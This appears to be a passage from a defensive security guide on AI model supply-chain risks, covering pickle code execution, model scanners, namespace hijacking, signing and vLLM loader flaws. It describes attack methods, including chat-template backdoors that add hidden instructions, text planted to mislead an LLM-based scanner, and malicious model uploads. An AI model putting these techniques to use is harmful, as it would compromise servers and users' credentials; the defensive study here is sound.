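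They tested the idea on a flaw that affected only servers with an enterprise licence. An attacker who could reach such a server could become its administrator without logging in and, on some servers, then run any code. LiteLLM finished the fix on 6 October, gave enterprise customers access to patched versions, and published the fix and advisory on 27 October.

This practice is most justified when attackers can work out a flaw faster than users can upgrade. Attacks on the SQL injection flaw began within 36 hours of disclosure, and many companies need longer to test and deploy a new version. Jensen and colleagues called the trial a success because customers had time to upgrade before attackers had the information they needed.

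Yet the trial was an unusually easy case because everyone affected was a paying customer. When a flaw also affects the free version, users outside the private registry remain exposed. Without an advisory, their scanners will report nothing, and they may not know to restrict access to the server. Jensen and colleagues were still considering how to include open-source users when they announced the permanent registry.

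The flaw also becomes harder to keep secret as more people receive the fix. Any customer with the patched package could compare it with the public one to look for the flaw, and a single stolen account could leak the fix. During the trial, the October attacker had access to all of LiteLLM's GitHub repositories for 11 days before the malicious release. If the private fix was in one of them, the attacker could have read it, but may not have done so, since Jensen and Wang describe someone who mainly wanted keys for model providers.

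The trial also put a heavy load on the release team, who had to build, test and publish every version twice while LiteLLM was already producing more backports than usual. Jensen and colleagues judged this unsustainable. LiteLLM relaxed its approval rule in the same period to speed up releases. Jensen and colleagues do not blame the private registry for that decision, but a security measure that overloads the release team can weaken other safeguards.

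Reaching customers was harder than building the registry. Some needed help to find or install the fix, and the secrecy lasted a week longer than planned. Private release is easier to defend when it has a short, fixed deadline and every affected user can get the patch. For a flaw in the free version, LiteLLM could at least publicly warn users to restrict access to the server, without describing the faulty code.

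The shop uses the free version of litellm, so it cannot count on early access. Its best protection is to keep the server off the public internet, limit which of the shop's programs can connect to it, and install routine updates even when the scanner finds nothing wrong.

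## Scanning third-party model files

No vulnerability database covers the chatbot's fine-tuned model, so the team needs a model scanner to check whether loading the file could run harmful code.

### Why loading a pickle file can run code

A trained model consists mostly of its weights, which are large tables of numbers. A Python program holds these tables in objects that also record details such as each table's shape. To save the model, the program writes the objects to a file, and another program later rebuilds them from it. PyTorch uses pickle for this by default.

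A pickle file contains data and a list of instructions for rebuilding the objects. Python's *pickle* documentation explains that the format stores classes and functions by name only, without their code. When the loader reaches a name, it imports that class or function from the software on the machine. For one table of weights, the instructions amount to this:

```
import   torch._utils._rebuild_tensor_v2
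collect  the table's shape, its layout and the location of its numbers
call     the imported function with those values
stop     and return the rebuilt table
```

An ordinary loader imports any function named in the file and calls it with any values the file supplies. In place of PyTorch's function, an attacker can name `os.system`, which runs an operating-system command. Python's documentation demonstrates this with a harmless pickle that prints "hello world". An attack like this can succeed even if the file then fails to load.

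Legitimate models need some of this flexibility. Python cannot rebuild every object just by copying its data back, so a class can define a `__reduce__` method that names a function for the loader to call. A loader that refused all function calls would reject many harmless models.

### What safetensors prevents

Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face designed for weights, contains no instructions. As Hugging Face describes the layout, the first eight bytes give the length of a header, and the header follows as JSON text. After it come the raw numbers. A header entry for one table might look like this:

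```json
{
  "layer1.weight": {
    "dtype": "F16",
    "shape": [4096, 4096],
    "data_offsets": [0, 33554432]
  }
}
```

A Safetensors loader reads the number type, shape and position of the data, then copies the numbers into memory. The file has no field that specifies a function, so the loader has none to call. PyTorch's *Safetensors* page says that the header cannot exceed 100 MB, which stops a malformed file from exhausting memory.

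The software that reads a safe format can still have bugs. In 2023 Trail of Bits audited the safetensors library for Hugging Face and two other AI organisations. The audit found no critical flaw that would let an attacker run code, according to EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*. But Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023) lists such a flaw in the tool that converted PyTorch files to safetensors. A converter usually has to load the pickle file first, so the example policy has the team convert its model in an isolated environment.

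Pickle is becoming less common but has not disappeared. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month. It found 9,544 pickle models in 929 of the repositories (9.3%), including some published by OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM.

An earlier count was much higher. In *PICKLEBALL*, Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) found pickle models in 44.9% of popular repositories in March 2025. They counted repositories of any age, and many older ones keep a pickle copy beside the safetensors version. The difference between the two figures suggests that newer projects avoid pickle, but it doesn't show that pickle use fell by four fifths in a year.

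### The other files in a model repository

Safetensors protects only the loading of weights, but a model repository usually contains several other files, and one of them may be a pickle. Kellas and colleagues found fine-tuned versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 that came with a pickle file of training settings. A team that checks only the format of the weights could overlook such a file.

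Some repositories include Python code for a new type of model. A loading library can import and run that code if the user allows it, whatever format the weights are in. *4M Models Scanned*, a report from the model-scanning company Protect AI, also describes custom layers and configuration files that make a framework load code. Keras, another machine-learning framework, had a severe flaw of this kind, CVE-2025-1550.

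Configuration files can do harm in other ways too. *A Rusty Link in the AI Supply Chain* (2025) describes settings that read or write files on the user's machine, contact unknown websites, or fetch a model from a different repository. A scan of the first repository would not cover a model fetched from another one. The study's tool, ConfigScan, starts by checking the names and values of these settings against rules.

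Language models also need a chat template, a text pattern that arranges a conversation in the layout the model expects. GGUF, a format that packages weights and settings in one file, stores the template as text. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) explains that inference software loads the template automatically and that anyone can change it with an ordinary file editor. *BadTemplate* (2026) points out that an altered template can add instructions the user never sees. A scan for dangerous pickle imports would not find these instructions, but the shop can check for changes by comparing its model's template with the base model's.

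### How model scanners work

Python's pickletools module lists the instructions in a pickle file without running them. A basic scanner collects the names of all the functions the file would import and compares them with a list.

ModelScan mainly uses a list of forbidden functions. It flags names on the list, such as `os.system`, and accepts names that aren't on it, so it raises few false alarms but can miss dangerous functions its developers didn't think to include. Researchers have made harmful test files that scanners using forbidden lists failed to flag.

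Fickling, a tool from Trail of Bits, uses a list of allowed functions and flags everything else. This is safer in principle, but machine-learning libraries use many functions of their own to rebuild models, and Fickling's default list has only a few of Python's built-in ones. In tests by Qin and colleagues, it flagged nearly every harmless model. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, combines a list of allowed functions with a list of blocked ones.

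The name of a function that a model file calls is often not enough to show whether the file is malicious. For example, when YOLO image-recognition models load, they legitimately use Python's `getattr` function, which fetches a named part of an object. An attacker could use the same function as one step towards running a command.

Another approach is to load the file on an isolated machine and watch what it does. ModelTracer does this and looks for actions such as starting a program or opening a network connection. When Kellas and colleagues tested it, it raised no false alarms on 252 harmless models but missed 40 of 84 models labelled malicious, because its list of suspicious actions was too short. Any harmful code in the file runs during such a test, so the machine must have no real credentials and no route to the company's network.

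A restricted loader applies an allowed list at the moment of loading, so the file cannot use other functions even if nobody scanned it. Python's documentation shows how to build one by replacing the method that looks up names. A shortened version could be:

```python
class RestrictedUnpickler(pickle.Unpickler):
    def find_class(self, module, name):
        if (module, name) in ALLOWED:
            return super().find_class(module, name)
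        raise pickle.UnpicklingError("function not allowed")
```

PyTorch has its own restricted loader, which developers select with `weights_only=True`. It has been the default since PyTorch 2.6. The chatbot uses PyTorch 2.5.1, where the team would have to turn the loader on, and even then CVE-2025-32434 makes it unsafe.

A newer flaw in the restricted loader could let a malicious file corrupt memory and perhaps run code. PyTorch 2.10.0 fixes it, according to GitHub's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026). That record lists the PyPI package as "pytorch", but its name on PyPI is "torch", so a scanner that relied on this record alone would find no match in a normal installation. The restricted loader is on by default, but PyTorch's *torch.load* page still warns developers never to load data from an untrusted source.

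The restriction also blocks some harmless models. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files and found that 219 (15.4%) had at least one model that PyTorch's default list would reject. Users had downloaded those 219 repositories 79.6 million times in a month. Library developers sometimes turn the restriction off. Flair, a text-analysis library, does this to load its own models.

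### The scanners on Hugging Face

*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) calls Hugging Face the only major model site with built-in scanners. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* page says the site scans every file in a repository at each commit. A badge beside the file shows the result, and visitors see a warning if any file in the repository is unsafe.

Hugging Face began with two scans of its own. One runs ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program that does not detect pickle exploits. The other reads the instructions in each pickle file, lists the file's imports on its page and highlights any that look suspicious. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* page warns that the import scan "is not 100% foolproof" and that staff maintain the lists of safe and unsafe imports on a best-effort basis.

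Several companies now add their own scan results to Hugging Face. According to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page for Protect AI, the company's Guardian tool scans files in public repositories, including Keras files, which can also run code. VirusTotal (2025), a service that collects results from many malware scanners, added its reports in October 2025. Cisco has also agreed to scan every public file.

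These scanners look for different things. Protect AI treats any code that runs during loading as suspicious, whatever its purpose, because attackers can disguise harmful code. JFrog's tool tries to distinguish malicious code from harmless code, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page for JFrog. A harmless model that runs code during loading could therefore get a warning from Protect AI and a clean result from JFrog, even if both tools are working as intended.

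Protect AI reported that by April 2025 it had scanned 4.47 million model versions and found 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. Protect AI defines these issues broadly, so many of those models may be harmless. JFrog says its approach eliminates 96% of the false positives from scanners on Hugging Face, but this is the company's own figure for a product it sells.

In Qin and colleagues' sample of 9,544 pickle models, Hugging Face had labelled 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The researchers read the instructions in all 21 "unsafe" files and found nothing malicious. Most were YOLO models that used `getattr` in the ordinary way. The researchers did not read the files labelled "safe" by hand, so their check provides little evidence of how much malware Hugging Face misses.

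The other 685 models had no valid scan result. According to Hugging Face, a missing badge can mean that the scan is waiting, is running or has failed, so the shop should not treat it as a clean result. Only people who look at the website see the badges, so a vLLM server that downloads its model at startup could fetch a flagged file without anyone seeing the warning, unless the team adds a check. The check should cover the exact commit the server uses.

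### PickleBall: a list derived from library code

A fixed list of allowed functions will be too short for some models. PickleBall, built by Kellas and colleagues, creates a separate list for each machine-learning library from the library's source code. It is designed for users who trust the library but not the model file, and who know which type of model to expect.

Suppose a library contains these two classes:

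```python
class WeightTable:
    def __reduce__(self):
        return read_weights, (self.filename,)

class ShopModel:
    def __init__(self, weights: WeightTable):
        self.weights = weights
```

PickleBall would derive the policy for `ShopModel` like this:

1. `ShopModel` has no `__reduce__` method, so a file may import the class.
2. A `ShopModel` contains a `WeightTable`, so the analysis moves on to that class.
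3. `WeightTable` has a `__reduce__` method that returns `read_weights`, so a file may import and call that function.
4. The function's only argument is a file name, which is plain text, so the analysis ends.

The policy has one list of allowed imports and a shorter list of allowed calls. `os.system` is on neither list, because rebuilding a `ShopModel` never requires it. PickleBall then replaces Python's normal pickle loader with one that enforces the policy.

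Reading source code cannot reveal everything a harmless model might contain, since Python programs can attach new data to an object at any time. When a file requests an unlisted import, PickleBall therefore inserts an inert placeholder and raises an error only if something tries to use it. In 12 Flair models, for example, the unlisted items were leftover training details that the application never needed.

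Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on 252 harmless models from 16 libraries and 84 models labelled malicious, and ran three other tools on the same files:

| Tool | Harmless models accepted | Malicious models flagged or blocked |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 236 of 252 | 75 of 84 |
| ModelTracer | 252 of 252 | 44 of 84 |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | 157 of 252 | 84 of 84 |
| PickleBall | 201 of 252 | 84 of 84 |

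PickleBall accepted 79.8% of the harmless models and blocked everything labelled malicious. Of the 51 harmless models it rejected, 44 were YOLO models, some of which used inconsistent names for the same functions. It accepted 182 of the 189 harmless models from the other libraries. Every model it accepted produced the same outputs as when loaded with the ordinary loader, so the placeholders had not damaged them.

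The method is fast enough to use in practice. Making a policy took a median of 14 seconds per library, and a team has to repeat this only when the library changes. Enforcing the policy added a median of 1.75% to loading time.

The perfect blocking score is weak evidence that PickleBall can stop new kinds of attack, because two existing scanners had found 82 of the 84 malicious models. Qin and colleagues later examined one of the 84 and concluded that it was harmless. Five of the 16 libraries also needed small manual changes before PickleBall could analyse them.

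An attacker might still find a way to do harm using only the functions PickleBall permits. Kellas and colleagues knew of no such attack on a model, but didn't rule one out. PickleBall also doesn't check the weights, so it would load a model with a learned backdoor.

### DITTO: checking how a file uses a function

DITTO is a scanner that tries to tell a harmless use of `getattr` from a harmful one. It works in four steps:

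1. It starts the loading function that the user would normally call, so that PyTorch or another framework finds the pickle data inside the file.
2. Before the pickle instructions run, DITTO takes over. It follows them in order but only records the risky imports, calls and changes, without carrying them out.
3. It discards the routine steps, which shortens the record by 89% on average.
4. A language model reads the rest, decides whether it looks like normal rebuilding of a model, and explains why.

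In one malicious file, DITTO reduced 258 recorded steps to two. The file imported `eval`, which runs text as Python code, then called it on text the attacker had written. In a YOLO model, DITTO recorded `getattr` fetching a normal part of the image detector, and the language model classified the call as harmless.

Qin and colleagues tested DITTO and three older scanners on 959 harmless models and 92 malicious ones. The error rates cover only the files that each scanner managed to read:

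| Scanner | Files read | False alarms | Malicious models missed | Time per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.16 seconds |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% | 0.21 seconds |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.25 seconds |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% | 4.21 seconds |

DITTO's false-alarm rate is an average over three runs, which produced 20 false alarms in total. In seven of these false alarms, the language model described the file as harmless and then labelled it malicious. In the other 13, the record did not contain enough information to show that an unusual step was safe.

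DITTO's accuracy depends heavily on the language model it uses. The main results used DeepSeek-V4-Flash. DITTO made no errors with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but with GPT-4.1-nano, a small and much older model, it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, though it raised only three false alarms. The 24 missed files were demonstrations that did something trivial, such as printing a message, so GPT-4.1-nano may have judged them by the damage they did.

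Even if the 92 files were a random sample of all malicious models, finding no misses among them would still be consistent with a true miss rate of about 3%. They weren't a random sample, because most came from the PickleBall collection and the rest were attacks that researchers had built. An attacker could also put text in the file to mislead the language model. One such attempt failed in a preliminary test, but Qin and colleagues acknowledge that a more sophisticated one might work.

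### How often an alarm would be right

Even with a 0.7% false-alarm rate, most alarms would be false if malicious models are rare. Suppose 1 model in 10,000 is malicious and DITTO scans a million models. If it caught all 100 malicious ones, it would also flag about 7,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only about 1.4% of its roughly 7,100 alarms would be correct.

The general formula is:

```
share of alarms that are right = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)
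```

Here p is the share of models that are malicious, d is the share of those that the scanner detects, and f is its false-alarm rate. The answer depends heavily on p:

| Malicious models | DITTO alarms that are right | PickleScan alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 59% | 3.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 12.5% | 0.35% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.4% | 0.035% |

Nobody has a reliable figure for p. Protect AI has flagged 51,700 models, but that number can't be used to estimate p because it includes models with harmless code. Qin and colleagues found no malicious models among the 706 they inspected by hand, but those came from popular repositories. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026), which tests a tool that monitors models as they run, reports four malicious samples found on Hugging Face. One would have given an attacker remote control of the user's machine, and Hugging Face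 removed it within two days of it being reported.

The false-alarm rate could also be lower in ordinary use, because the test collection included the 21 files that Hugging Face had wrongly labelled unsafe and many YOLO models, which scanners often misclassify. But if 1 in 10,000 models is malicious, even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would mean that only about 9% of alarms were correct.

An alarm that is right 1.4% of the time is still useful. It raises the chance that a model is malicious from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 70, which is reason to read DITTO's explanation before loading the file. It doesn't justify having Hugging Face delete flagged models automatically, because that would remove about 70 harmless uploads for every malicious one.

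The shop can be stricter. If it considers ten harmless pickle models a year, DITTO has about a 7% chance of raising at least one false alarm. After a false alarm, the team would have to do a short review or choose another model, while loading a malicious file could expose every credential on the server. The shop's model may also be more likely than average to contain malware, because it came from a stranger rather than a well-known publisher.

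## Controlling which models the application may load

Programs that fetch a model by name can load a flagged file without anyone seeing the warning on Hugging Face. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) measured how often public projects use models that a scanner has already flagged.

### Flagged models in public projects

The researchers took the 16,977 models that Protect AI's public database had flagged as of January 2026 and searched GitHub and Hugging Face for their names:

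| Where they looked | What they found |
|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 of the models (22.1%), named in 21,313 places across 5,040 repositories |
| Software packages | 185 packages, from 111 repositories that name a flagged model |
| Fine-tuned models | 419 models built on 136 of the flagged ones |
| Hugging Face Spaces, which are hosted applications | 1,239 applications that name a flagged model |

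A program can name a model without loading it. The flagged model with the most mentions (976) is one Hugging Face made for automated tests. The packages are mostly container images and may not contain the model's files. But the search also missed private code and any model name that a program builds at runtime.

The flagged model most widely used outside testing is distilbert-student, which classifies text as positive, neutral or negative. Nguyen and colleagues found it 594 times in 449 repositories and in 82 Spaces. Others have fine-tuned it into 24 more models, only four of which use safetensors. Several of the rest triggered pickle warnings, so the flagged content may have spread to them.

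To learn how programs use flagged models, the researchers analysed 1,156 Python files. They turned each file into a graph of how values move through the code, then searched the graphs for recurring shapes. They sorted the results into four patterns, which in simplified form look like this:

```python
# Direct usage
pipeline("someone/model")

# Local propagation
name = "someone/model"
pipeline(name)

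# Method propagation
def load_model(name):
    return pipeline(name)
load_model("someone/model")

# Condition-guarded propagation
if not saved_copy:
    pipeline("someone/model")
```

None of the recurring patterns checked the file's hash, signature or origin. The conditions in the fourth pattern tested practical matters, such as whether a saved copy existed. In one project, the conditional code loaded a downloaded file with PyTorch's restricted loader turned off.

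Such checks are probably rare, but the study can't show that nobody makes them. The search kept only the 50 most frequent patterns for each library. The researchers had also removed most text values from the graphs, and pinned revisions are text values, so the search could have missed them.

Nguyen and colleagues then examined 554 places where code loads a flagged model in a way that could trigger the flagged problem, and judged that 553 lacked the right safeguard. That count overstates the danger, because they treated a call to `torch.load` as unsafe if it didn't mention the restricted loader, even though that loader is now the default. In 48 places, though, developers had explicitly allowed code shipped with the model to run.

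### Why "flagged" does not mean "malicious"

The database, which the security company Palo Alto Networks now hosts, rates problems as "suspicious" or "unsafe". According to Protect AI's *PAIT-PKL-101*, a suspicious pickle file contains a questionable operation that the company has not conclusively found to be malicious. Even a model from Nvidia's own account is rated suspicious, according to Palo Alto Networks' *nvidia / GEM-X*.

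Distilbert-student has a more serious code, PAIT-PYTCH-100, which Palo Alto Networks' *ScanMe / Models* lists as "unsafe". Nguyen and colleagues call the model confirmed malicious, but they relied on the scanner's automatic label and report no harmful payload. Qin and colleagues found nothing malicious in the 21 files Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe". Kellas and colleagues reviewed a flagged Flair model with more than a million downloads and found it harmless too.

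A scanner can also flag a file that the application never opens. Hugging Face's *distilbert-base-multilingual-cased-sentiments-student* lists a safetensors copy of the model's weights. The Transformers library normally loads the safetensors copy if there is one, so many programs that use this model probably never load its pickle file. Protect AI's *abyesses / finetuning-sentiment-model-5000-amazon_cm* rates a whole repository "unsafe" although its weights are in safetensors, likely because of a leftover file of training settings, `training_args.bin`.

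A flag is a good reason to block a model until someone has examined it, but it is not evidence that 5,040 projects are running malware.

### Why a model's name is not enough

A model's name on Hugging Face combines an account name and a model name, as in `example-user/shop-support-7b`. Loading a model by this name is risky because the owner can replace the files, and because anyone can register the account name again if the owner deletes the account.

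*Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) describes two ways to exploit this. In the simpler case, the owner deletes the account, and programs that request its models start getting errors. An attacker then registers the account name and uploads a malicious model under the old model name. The programs start working again, but they now load the attacker's file.

The other case is harder to notice because programs that load the model keep working throughout. The owner transfers the model to a new account, and Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address. The owner then deletes the old account. When an attacker registers the old account's name and recreates the model, the redirect stops and programs receive the malicious version.

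Saraf and Balassiano tried this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, both of which offered models from deleted Hugging Face accounts. For each platform, they registered an abandoned account name and uploaded a model that opened a connection back to them. When they deployed the models, they gained access to the environments running them. Google now checks daily for models whose accounts have disappeared. The researchers also found reusable names in thousands of public code repositories.

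Pinning a revision prevents this substitution:

```python
AutoModel.from_pretrained(
    "example-user/shop-support-7b",
    revision="9b2e41c7d05f86a3e1784cb92d60f5a8137ce4d9",
)
```

An attacker's new repository would not contain that commit, so the program would stop with an error.

### The controls, in order

A pinned revision is one of seven controls that a team can combine:

| Control | What it stops | What can still get through |
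|---|---|---|
| Approved list | Models that nobody has reviewed | Anything the reviewers missed |
| Internal mirror | Changes and deletions on the public site | A harmful file that the team copied |
| Pinned revision and hash | A different file under an approved name | Harmful code in the approved file |
| Format rule | Code inside the weight files | Code in the repository's other files |
| Refusal of code shipped with the model | Python files from the uploader | Flaws in the loading software |
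| Restricted loader | Calls to unlisted functions in a pickle file | Flaws in the loader and misuse of listed functions |
| Isolation | Theft of credentials and attacks on other machines | Harm inside the isolated environment |

A written list of approved models doesn't stop anyone from downloading another one. A company can enforce the list by letting its model servers reach only an internal mirror, which is its own store of model files. Each entry on the list should name a version, as the Australian Cyber Security Centre advises.

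The server needs the hash as well as the revision, because someone could alter a file after the team has downloaded it.

Even after the format rule bans pickle, the team may need the restricted loader to open a pickle file once and convert it.

Isolation limits the damage when the other controls fail. In the Vertex AI test, Saraf and Balassiano reached only a dedicated container with limited access to Google's cloud. On Azure, they obtained the permissions of the machine serving the model, which gave them initial access to the customer's cloud environment. The shop's vLLM server should therefore hold no cloud credentials. Isolation can't protect the customer messages that the model has to read.

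### What model signing proves

To sign a model, the publisher's software hashes every file and lists the hashes and file paths in a manifest, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains. The publisher then signs the manifest. A user's software recomputes the hashes and checks the signature.

The user must also specify whose signature to expect, since an attacker can sign a malicious model too. IBM, for instance, tells users of its signed Granite models to check for a particular IBM email address.

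Sigstore, a free signing service, lets a publisher sign files by logging in to an existing account. Sigstore's *Security model* treats a valid login token as sufficient proof of identity. A signature therefore proves only that someone with access to the account signed these exact files. That person could be an attacker, as in the October litellm release, although the owner can discover the misuse through Sigstore's public log.

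Google (2025) recommends signing a model during training and checking the signature at every later step. The guarantee holds only if nobody has compromised the training system. A signature also provides no information about the training data. OpenSSF plans to add data sources to its signature format, but a publisher could sign a false list of sources.

The stranger who uploaded the chatbot's model didn't sign it, but the shop can sign its own approved copy using OpenSSF's tool and an ordinary key pair. The server could then check the signature to confirm that the shop's team had approved the files.

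### Flaws in the loading software

Requiring safetensors and refusing outside code protect an application only if the loading software enforces these restrictions. vLLM has failed to do so several times.

A model's configuration file can contain an `auto_map` entry, which names Python code for the loader to import. vLLM should import that code only when the setting `trust_remote_code` is on. According to OSV's *GHSA-2pc9-4j83-qjmr* (2026), versions from 0.10.1 up to the fix in 0.14.0 imported it even when the setting was off. This flaw, CVE-2026-22807, let anyone who controlled the model repository run code on the server at startup, whatever format the weights were in.

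OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2015* describes how an attacker could exploit an earlier flaw, CVE-2025-66448, by publishing a harmless-looking repository whose configuration fetched code from a second, malicious one. A team that had pinned the first repository would still have run whatever code was in the second.

The maintainers fixed both flaws but missed two places where vLLM's files for particular model types set `trust_remote_code` to true, overriding the user's choice. OSV's *GHSA-7972-pg2x-xr59* (2026) lists 0.18.0 as the version that fixes this third flaw, CVE-2026-27893. The shop has to upgrade vLLM anyway to replace PyTorch 2.5.1, and the vLLM releases with that PyTorch came out before 0.10.1. Upgrading to any version from 0.10.1 to 0.17.1 would introduce CVE-2026-27893.

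Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, found similar problems in three other libraries, including Nvidia's NeMo, all of which could run code from a model's metadata.

PyTorch's restricted loader has also needed repeated fixes. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2286* (2026) gives the correct package name for the flaw fixed in version 2.10.0, so a scanner that reads it can find the flaw even though GitHub's record has the wrong name. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-139* (2026) describes a flaw in how version 2.10.0 itself loads another file type, which had a public exploit and no response from the project at the time. Because a patched loader can still have flaws like this, it should run in isolation.

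### A model-admission rule for the chatbot

The shop could adopt this rule, with exceptions handled as in the example policy:

1. Model servers load models only from the shop's mirror and have no route to the public internet.
2. A security engineer and the product owner approve each model by account, commit and purpose. A new commit needs a new approval.
3. The team downloads the files to an isolated machine, records a hash for each and scans them. It rejects any model with harmful code and investigates every other alarm before continuing.
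4. The mirror accepts weights only in safetensors, plus the text files that the model needs. It accepts no Python or pickle files.
5. The configuration may not refer to outside code or to another repository. If the chat template differs from the base model's, someone must review the difference.
6. The team may open a pickle file only to convert it. It uses the restricted loader in PyTorch 2.10.0 or later, on a disposable machine with no credentials or network access.
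7. The team signs the approved folder, and the server checks the signature before each load.
8. The server runs vLLM 0.18.0 or later, with `trust_remote_code` off.

To check the chatbot's current model, the team starts with the commit in its AI-BOM. Even if the uploader's account still exists, the address doesn't redirect, and the scan finds only the functions that PyTorch normally uses to rebuild weights, the model fails rule 4 because its weights are in a pickle file. The team can choose another model or convert this one.

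Hugging Face has a bot that offers safetensors copies of pickle models. It says each copy is equivalent to the original, with no way to put code in it. But according to The Hacker News, the security company HiddenLayer found in 2024 that a malicious model could take over the conversion service. An attacker could then propose changes to any repository on the site in the bot's name.

A malicious model could attack the shop's converter in the same way, so the team uses a new machine for each conversion and deletes it afterwards. The conversion itself is short:

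```python
import torch
from safetensors.torch import save_file

weights = torch.load("pytorch_model.bin",
                     weights_only=True, map_location="cpu")
weights = {name: table.clone().contiguous()
           for name, table in weights.items()}
save_file(weights, "model.safetensors", metadata={"format": "pt"})
```

If the restricted loader rejects the file, the team should choose another model and leave the restriction on. If the conversion works, the team checks that every table in the new file has the same name, shape and values as in the original.

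Suppose the repository also contains `training_args.bin`. The chatbot doesn't need it, so the team leaves it out of the mirror. The configuration has no `auto_map` entry and the chat template matches the base model's, so the model passes rule 5. The team signs the folder, and the server checks the signature and starts the model with this command:

```
HF_HUB_OFFLINE=1 vllm serve /models/shop-support-7b \
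    --load-format safetensors
```

The first setting stops the Hugging Face library from contacting the site. `trust_remote_code` is off by default, so the command doesn't mention it.

The server still fails rule 8 because its vLLM version is too old. The converted model can run there only under the 30-day exception the team granted for PyTorch.

The converted file has a different hash from the original pickle file. If researchers later report the stranger's upload as malicious, they will probably publish the original's hash, so the team keeps both hashes in the AI-BOM.

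## What can be scanned when the model is a hosted API

The hosted model that answers when vLLM fails runs on the provider's machines, so the shop has no weights, lockfile or container image to scan for it. It can inspect only its own side of the connection:

| Part | Who can inspect it | What the shop can check |
|---|---|---|
| Client package, if there is one | The shop | Version, hash and advisories |
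| Gateway (litellm) | The shop | Version, advisories and settings |
| Connectors to tools, such as MCP servers | Whoever runs them | The same, for connectors it runs itself |
| Configuration | The shop | Model name, key permissions and what goes into logs |
| Weights | The provider | Only the model's name and answers |
| Inference server and its packages | The provider | Nothing directly |
| Request router and safety filters | The provider | Only changes that show up in the answers |

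The provider could be running a version of vLLM with a known flaw, and no scan by the shop would find it.

### Customer-side flaws that expose the provider account

Flaws on the customer's side can expose data stored with the provider. Pydantic AI, a Python framework for building agents, had such a flaw in 2026. A user's browser could send the application a message history that referred to a stored file. The application passed the reference on without checking it, and the provider fetched the file using the application's credentials. A user could therefore read someone else's files.

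Ordinary matching can find this flaw because Rapid7 lists the affected versions, which are every release from 1.65.0 to 1.105.0 and the first five betas of 2.0.0. However, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3693* (2026) lists the flaw under `pydantic-ai-slim`, so a scanner that finds only `pydantic-ai` in a requirements file would not match that record.

Gateways can leak keys too. In March 2026 LiteLLM reported a bug involving custom guardrails, which are checks on a model's inputs or outputs. If a guardrail returned the whole request, LiteLLM could copy the request's headers, including API keys, into its spending logs and monitoring data. Upgrading does not remove keys from old logs, so a team that used such a guardrail should also replace the keys.

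### The mistralai package and the Mistral service

In May 2026, TeamPCP, the group behind the March attack on litellm, released a malicious version of mistralai, Mistral's Python client. Mistral (2026) reports that version 2.4.6 was uploaded between 00:00 and 01:00 UTC on 12 May and removed between 03:00 and 04:00. When imported on Linux, the package downloaded a second file and ran it in the background to collect credentials. The attackers named this file `transformers.pyz`, after Hugging Face's Transformers library, so that it would look normal on a machine-learning server.

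OSV's *MAL-2026-3608* (2026) appeared at 05:49, about two hours after the removal, so matching against it could not have prevented an installation. A pin to 2.4.5 or a one-day waiting period would have kept 2.4.6 out. A provenance check could also have worked, because Mistral's normal releases use PyPI's Trusted Publishing and its repository had no tag, commit or release run for 2.4.6, according to GitLab's *GHSA-wx9m-wx4f-4cmg* (2026).

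Litellm was unaffected because, as Dholakia and Jaffer explain, it calls Mistral's API with httpx, a general-purpose library for web requests. Two applications could therefore have used the same Mistral model that morning and faced different risks:

| Event | Application that imports mistralai | Application that calls the API directly |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious client package | Exposed if it installs that version | Unaffected |
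| PyPI quarantines the package | New builds may fail | Unaffected |
| Break-in at the provider | Exposed | Exposed |

The second row applied in May because PyPI quarantined the whole mistralai project, including the safe versions. A team without its own copy of the package might not have been able to rebuild its application, even though the API still worked.

Customers can look for the malicious package themselves by checking the installed version and searching lockfiles, container images, caches and package mirrors for version 2.4.6, as Mistral advises. Mistral's investigation found that an affected developer device was involved and that the attack had no impact on the company's infrastructure, but customers cannot scan the hosted service to verify these findings.

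An attacker who steals an API key through a compromised client can also send requests as the customer, which is one reason Mistral advises replacing every secret that an affected machine could access.

Calling the API directly removes one package that attackers could tamper with, but the application still depends on others. The chatbot relies on litellm, which attackers compromised twice in 2026. The chatbot's developers could also import mistralai elsewhere in their code, so the team should check the whole environment.

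### Aliases and pinned versions

The shop can pin a commit and check the file's hash for its open model, but for a hosted model it can only send the model's name and trust the provider to run the right one.

Some model names are aliases, which the provider can point at a different model. In Google's Gemini API, the alias `gemini-flash-latest` switched to Gemini 3 Flash Preview on 21 January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May. An application that used the alias got a new model each time, with no change to its code or lockfile.

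A pinned name is supposed to keep referring to the same model. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* promises not to change the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID. But you can't always tell from a name whether it is pinned. `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the latest dated version of that model, while `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a pinned ID, because Anthropic stopped putting dates in its IDs with the 4.6 generation.

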